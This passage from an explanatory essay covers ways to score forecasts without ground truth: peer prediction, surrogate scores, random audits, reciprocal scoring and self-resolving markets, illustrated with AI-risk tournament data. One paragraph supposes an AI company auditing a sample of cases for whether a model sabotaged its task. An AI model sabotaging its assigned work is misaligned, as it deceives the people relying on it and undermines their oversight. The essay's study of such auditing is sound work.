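and a separate score rewards good predictions of the shares. (The "typical" prediction is a geometric mean.) If the group is large and everyone is honest, the answers in the example earn these scores, where higher is better.

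| | Hiding is common | Hiding is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 70% | 30% |
| Typical prediction of that share | 36% | 34% |
| Score for yes | 0.66 | −0.11 |
| Score for no | −0.75 | 0.06 |

Ann puts the chance of the first column at 21%, so saying yes earns her 0.05 on average and saying no earns −0.11. Ben, who has seen no signs, puts it at 5% and does better by saying no. This works in general because holding an opinion is some evidence that others hold it too, so each person expects their own view to be more common than the rest of the group predicts.

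This rewards honesty, but honest answers can still be wrong, for example if every engineer has seen the same misleading sign. Still, the second question can sometimes find an informed minority. In 2017 Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which made 21% fewer errors than majority vote on questions with known answers. For example, many people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that it is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong. Harrisburg therefore gets more votes than predicted, even if it loses. A minority view that everyone has already heard of, such as a high chance of AI catastrophe, gains less from this rule because people already expect some others to hold it.

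Experiments on whether people respond to such payments as intended have had mixed results. In *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information*, Peker pays people through an asset whose value depends on how many others say yes. In a field experiment, participants were more likely to admit to socially stigmatized behaviour that they could easily have denied. But when Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams tested a peer-prediction scheme in a repeated online game in 2014, players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, while most players without those payments told the truth.

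Coordination is a problem for these schemes because if everyone else always says no, a forecaster may earn the most by also saying no. The usual defence is to ask many similar questions and pay only for agreement beyond what habitual answers would produce. A regulator can do that with thousands of similar test results, but not with one question about the end of the century.

### Correcting a noisy answer, or checking a few

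Surrogate scoring rules, which Liu, Wang and Chen proposed in 2020, use other people's forecasts as a noisy substitute for the outcome and then correct for the noise. Suppose the substitute is wrong 20% of the time in either direction. Let S₁ be the forecaster's score if the event happens and S₀ the score if it doesn't. The corrected scores are

$$\tilde S_{yes} = \frac{0.8\,S_1 - 0.2\,S_0}{0.6}, \qquad \tilde S_{no} = \frac{0.8\,S_0 - 0.2\,S_1}{0.6}$$

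For Ann's 80% forecast, S₁ is 0.04 and S₀ is 0.64, so Ann gets −0.16 if the substitute is "yes" and 0.84 if it is "no". If the event happens, Ann's average score is 0.8 × (−0.16) + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.04, the Brier score Ann would have earned with the true answer. Over many questions, the errors in the substitutes average out.

The method has to estimate the 20% from the pattern of agreement among forecasters, which works if they make mistakes independently. If they instead share a mistake about AI, and the substitute is wrong 80% of the time on AI questions, Ann's average score on events that happen becomes 0.2 × (−0.16) + 0.8 × 0.84 = 0.64, which is the score for having been wrong.

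Peer prediction has done well on ordinary questions. In 2021, Wang, Liu and Chen used peer-prediction scores, without any track records, to decide which forecasters to weight more heavily. Across 14 sets of human forecasts, the resulting pools were consistently more accurate than those from a range of existing methods. This is the best evidence that better forecasters can be identified before any question resolves, although the errors people share may be larger on questions about AI.

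When finding the truth is expensive but possible, an analyst can check a random sample of questions. If the analyst checks one question in 20 and pays 20 times as much for it, a forecaster who doesn't know which questions will be checked has the same average reward for honesty as if every question were checked. In 2016 Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compared random checks, with a flat payment for unchecked questions, against a large class of peer-prediction schemes. The random checks gave stronger incentives for honesty and needed fewer checks.

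Forecasting the replication of scientific studies is a natural test of this idea. Replication Markets, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, asked people whether about 3,000 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up if repeated. The organizers could arrange repeats of only a small share, and forecasters didn't know which. The organizers also used surrogate scores to award prizes for survey answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an earlier set of replication markets, published in 2019, whose organizers settled them at the final prices because the replications were taking so long. The markets turned out to have predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the paper notes that this is no evidence for settling by price, since the traders believed they were in an ordinary market.

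An AI company could use random checks on questions such as whether a week-long expert investigation would find that a model had sabotaged its task. It could collect forecasts on 1,000 cases and pay to investigate 50 of them, chosen at random. Random checks can't help with distant questions, because a question about 2100 can't be checked now at any price. To use random checks on forecasts of a policy's effects, the government would have to let a lottery decide, at least occasionally, whether to adopt the policy.

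### Predicting the other team

Reciprocal scoring doesn't require knowing the true answer. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit people with strong track records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person makes a forecast, and their prize depends on its squared distance from the other team's median. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes a stable point of agreement.

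Forecasters can also settle on other answers. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. If they win a prize only when they all agree, all three answers are stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. Karger and colleagues argue that one participant who always does the work is enough to remove the lazy answers, provided the others know such a person is present and expect careful people to reach the same conclusion.

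They also consider a forecaster who would lose money by using a fact that the other team doesn't know. Their remedy is to make the teams large. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. This is reassuring if the fact is in an obscure article, but much less so if only employees of an AI company know it. If each person's chance is 1%, the other team misses the fact 61% of the time.

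Their first experiment used questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021, online participants forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers randomly split them into three groups. One was told that prizes would depend on accuracy against the outcome, another that prizes would depend on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and the third that nobody would score their forecasts. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, relative to the average of the unscored group, so lower is better.

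| Group | People | Error of the best guess | Error of the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored against the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters, scored against the outcome | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against the outcome on best guesses, but somewhat worse on the whole range, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Both scored groups beat the unscored group and spent slightly longer on the survey. But participants in the reciprocal group were predicting a panel they knew to be excellent. The experiment shows that people will work about as hard to match good forecasters as to match reality, but it did not test what happens when two teams have only each other to predict.

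### When both teams make the same mistake

The second experiment used two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters. In the summer of 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year and the next. They also estimated how 13 policies or bundles of policies would change the number if the government adopted them immediately, but nobody can observe the answers to those policy questions.

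The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. They expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the most effective single policy. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said their reports had differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

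The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were far too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the United States recorded nearly 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but the country had passed 316,000 by the end of September. Two teams that couldn't talk to each other had agreed closely, so a reciprocal score would have rewarded them.

Karger and colleagues' proof that reciprocal scoring encourages accuracy assumes that each forecaster receives information centred on the truth, with independent errors. A forecaster's best guess about the truth is then also their best guess about everyone else's average, and the errors cancel when the analyst pools the forecasts. If everyone's information is off in the same direction, forecasters still converge, but on the wrong number.

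Something close to that happened with AI in 2022, when the XPT's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which it later did. Suppose Ann had said 30% and the organizers had used reciprocal scoring on that question. Her squared error would have been 0.077 against a median of 2.3%, while someone who repeated the median would have had a perfect score of 0. Ann's Brier score against the outcome would have been 0.49, and the other person's would have been 0.95.

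Defenders can answer that nobody offers a better incentive for such questions, and that the COVID forecasts for 2020 were similar to other projections made well into September. Errors in the total also matter less if the client wants to know which of several policies helps most, because every policy's estimate starts from the same total. An analyst can also ask each person for two numbers, their own forecast and their prediction of the others' forecasts. Ann can then give 30% as her own forecast and 2.3% as her prediction without hurting her score, but her only incentive to make the 30% accurate is her wish to be right.

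### What reciprocal scores implied about AI risk

The XPT used this two-number version for questions that would resolve after 2030. Hadshar compares everyone's forecasts of AI risk with those of the 20% of each group who best predicted other people's answers. Catastrophe means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 are left. The figures are medians.

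| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All 88 superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best 16 at predicting others | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts (about 30) | 12% | 3% |
| Best 5 at predicting others | 3% | 0.24% |

The pattern held for every source of risk in the tournament. Weighting people by short-run accuracy would barely change the pooled estimate, but keeping only those who best predicted other people's forecasts would cut the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI to a quarter of its value and the experts' to a twelfth.

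Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that scoring people on their predictions of the crowd identifies good forecasters almost as well as scoring them on outcomes. If that holds for distant questions, the lower estimates deserve more weight. But the evidence comes from questions that resolve soon. The superforecasters' advantage in the XPT also came entirely from predicting one another, since they and the experts predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years, so their advantage may reflect familiarity with one another's views rather than forecasting skill.

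Holding an unusual view also makes it harder to predict the median. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be. They interpret this as a sign that people look for confirmation when embarrassing feedback is far away. Even a perfect reasoner could reasonably overestimate somewhat, for the same reason that Ann expects more engineers to say yes than Ben does, but this justification is weaker after four months of discussion with the other participants. Either way, a low reciprocal score may show only that someone disagrees with the group and doesn't realize how much.

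These scores might be more useful for the work that supports a forecast. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes asking people to predict others' judgements of which early questions are informative, which explanations are insightful and which measures would reduce a risk most. No outcome directly settles these matters, and most panels don't currently score them.

### Markets that settle on their own prices

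A market can also pay out by its own final price. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, argue that traders in such a market should come to bet as if the event would decide the payout, even though their payouts depend on how others bet. Traders need a common guide, and the question is the only one they can all see. In their laboratory experiment, people traded much as they would in an ordinary market. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), in *Self-resolving information markets*, then matched each self-resolving market with an ordinary one on the same question. The paired prices were more strongly correlated than those of random pairs, and average accuracy was practically the same for both kinds of market.

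*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* argues against this because a contract that pays only its own price is a bubble. Settling a market at its final price probably works when nobody cares about the price itself, but AI companies would care about the price in a market on AGI. In an ordinary market, if someone pushes the price too high, other traders can profit by betting against them and holding until the event. In a market that settles at its final price, whoever pushed the price up gets paid if it stays up, so other traders have no dependable reason to push it back down.

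Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a version that makes this harder. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and report a probability once. After each report the market closes with some small probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last forecast, r, then stands in for the truth. If Ann moved the forecast from q₀ to q₁, Ann's payment is proportional to

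$$r \ln\frac{q_1}{q_0} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

This measures how much closer Ann moved the forecast to the final one, using cross-entropy, the logarithmic score averaged over the last forecaster's probabilities. Suppose the forecast stood at 50% and the organizers multiply the formula by $100.

| Ann reports | Final forecast 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −$10 | −$2 | $6 | $14 |
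| 70% | −$26 | −$9 | $8 | $25 |
| 80% | −$50 | −$22 | $5 | $33 |

The payment rises in a straight line with the final forecast, so only the average final forecast Ann expects matters to her decision. If Ann expects that average to be 70%, reporting 70% earns the most on average.

Reporting her true belief gives Ann the best expected score only if she expects the final forecast to equal that belief on average. That holds if the later forecasters are honest, believe Ann's report and combine it correctly with what they learn. But Ann might score higher by misleading them. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market starts at 50%, and Ann's private information will justify either 49% or 99%. The next and last forecaster knows almost nothing and will copy Ann's report. If Ann's information justifies 49%, reporting 49% scores −0.69, but reporting 99% scores −0.06, because matching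 forecasts score higher when they are more confident.

If many people with information of their own forecast after Ann, their information outweighs any lie she tells. The market therefore pays the last k forecasters a flat fee and uses the formula for everyone before them. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that for large enough k, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. With a smaller k, a forecaster can gain at most a small amount by lying, so honesty is an approximate equilibrium.

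In their bound, k depends heavily on what each person knows. Suppose each forecaster sees one independent clue that is right 70% of the time. Then 45 people after Ann are enough to keep her expectation of the final forecast within one percentage point of her real belief, whatever she reports. If the organizers also want an average of 55 forecasters before those 45, the market should have a 1% chance of closing after each report, and Ann will get the flat fee 36% of the time. If the clues are right only 55% of the time, the bound rises to about 460 people, more than twice as many as took part in the XPT.

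The proof also assumes that everyone is rational, starts from the same prior beliefs, and has information that is independent of other people's once the outcome is given. Ordinary market theory makes these assumptions too, but the outcome still corrects an ordinary market when they fail. Independence matters most here because it makes the last forecaster a good substitute for the truth. Forecasters share much of their evidence about AI, so 45 later forecasters may add only as much information as five independent ones would. Srinivasan and colleagues say that people's information may not be independent and call experiments on their design the most important next step.

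This design has other equilibria, but they pay little. If everyone repeats the opening forecast, the formula pays zero because nobody has improved on an earlier forecast. A variant that pays each person according to the forecast made a fixed number of places later is riskier, because people could alternate between 0% and 100% and earn unlimited amounts. Settling everyone against the same final forecast avoids that.

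Random closing also limits manipulation. If 5 of 50 forecasters want a high number whatever the truth, one of them will be last about 10% of the time. Averaging the last several forecasts would reduce the influence of any one forecaster. The manipulators can still mislead honest participants who believe their reports. Organizers could instead finish with a group of trusted forecasters, but they would then have to decide whom to trust, which is the problem the market was supposed to solve.

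Paying by a later forecast has one advantage over reciprocal scoring, which compares people at a single moment. Someone who sees early that AI is moving fast will profit if other forecasters come to agree before the market closes. The median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from 2033 to 2030 in four months of 2026, and a self-resolving market that closed in October would have rewarded anyone who had said 2030 in June. They would have been paid even if AGI then took until 2050, because the market corrects only the errors that forecasters notice before it closes.

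This makes the design weakest on a catastrophe that comes without warning. Suppose the market forecast is 2%, but Ann thinks the risk is 20% and expects no visible signs beforehand. She should then expect the final forecast to still be about 2%. Moving the market to 20% would cost her $15 in the example above, while agreeing with the crowd would cost nothing.
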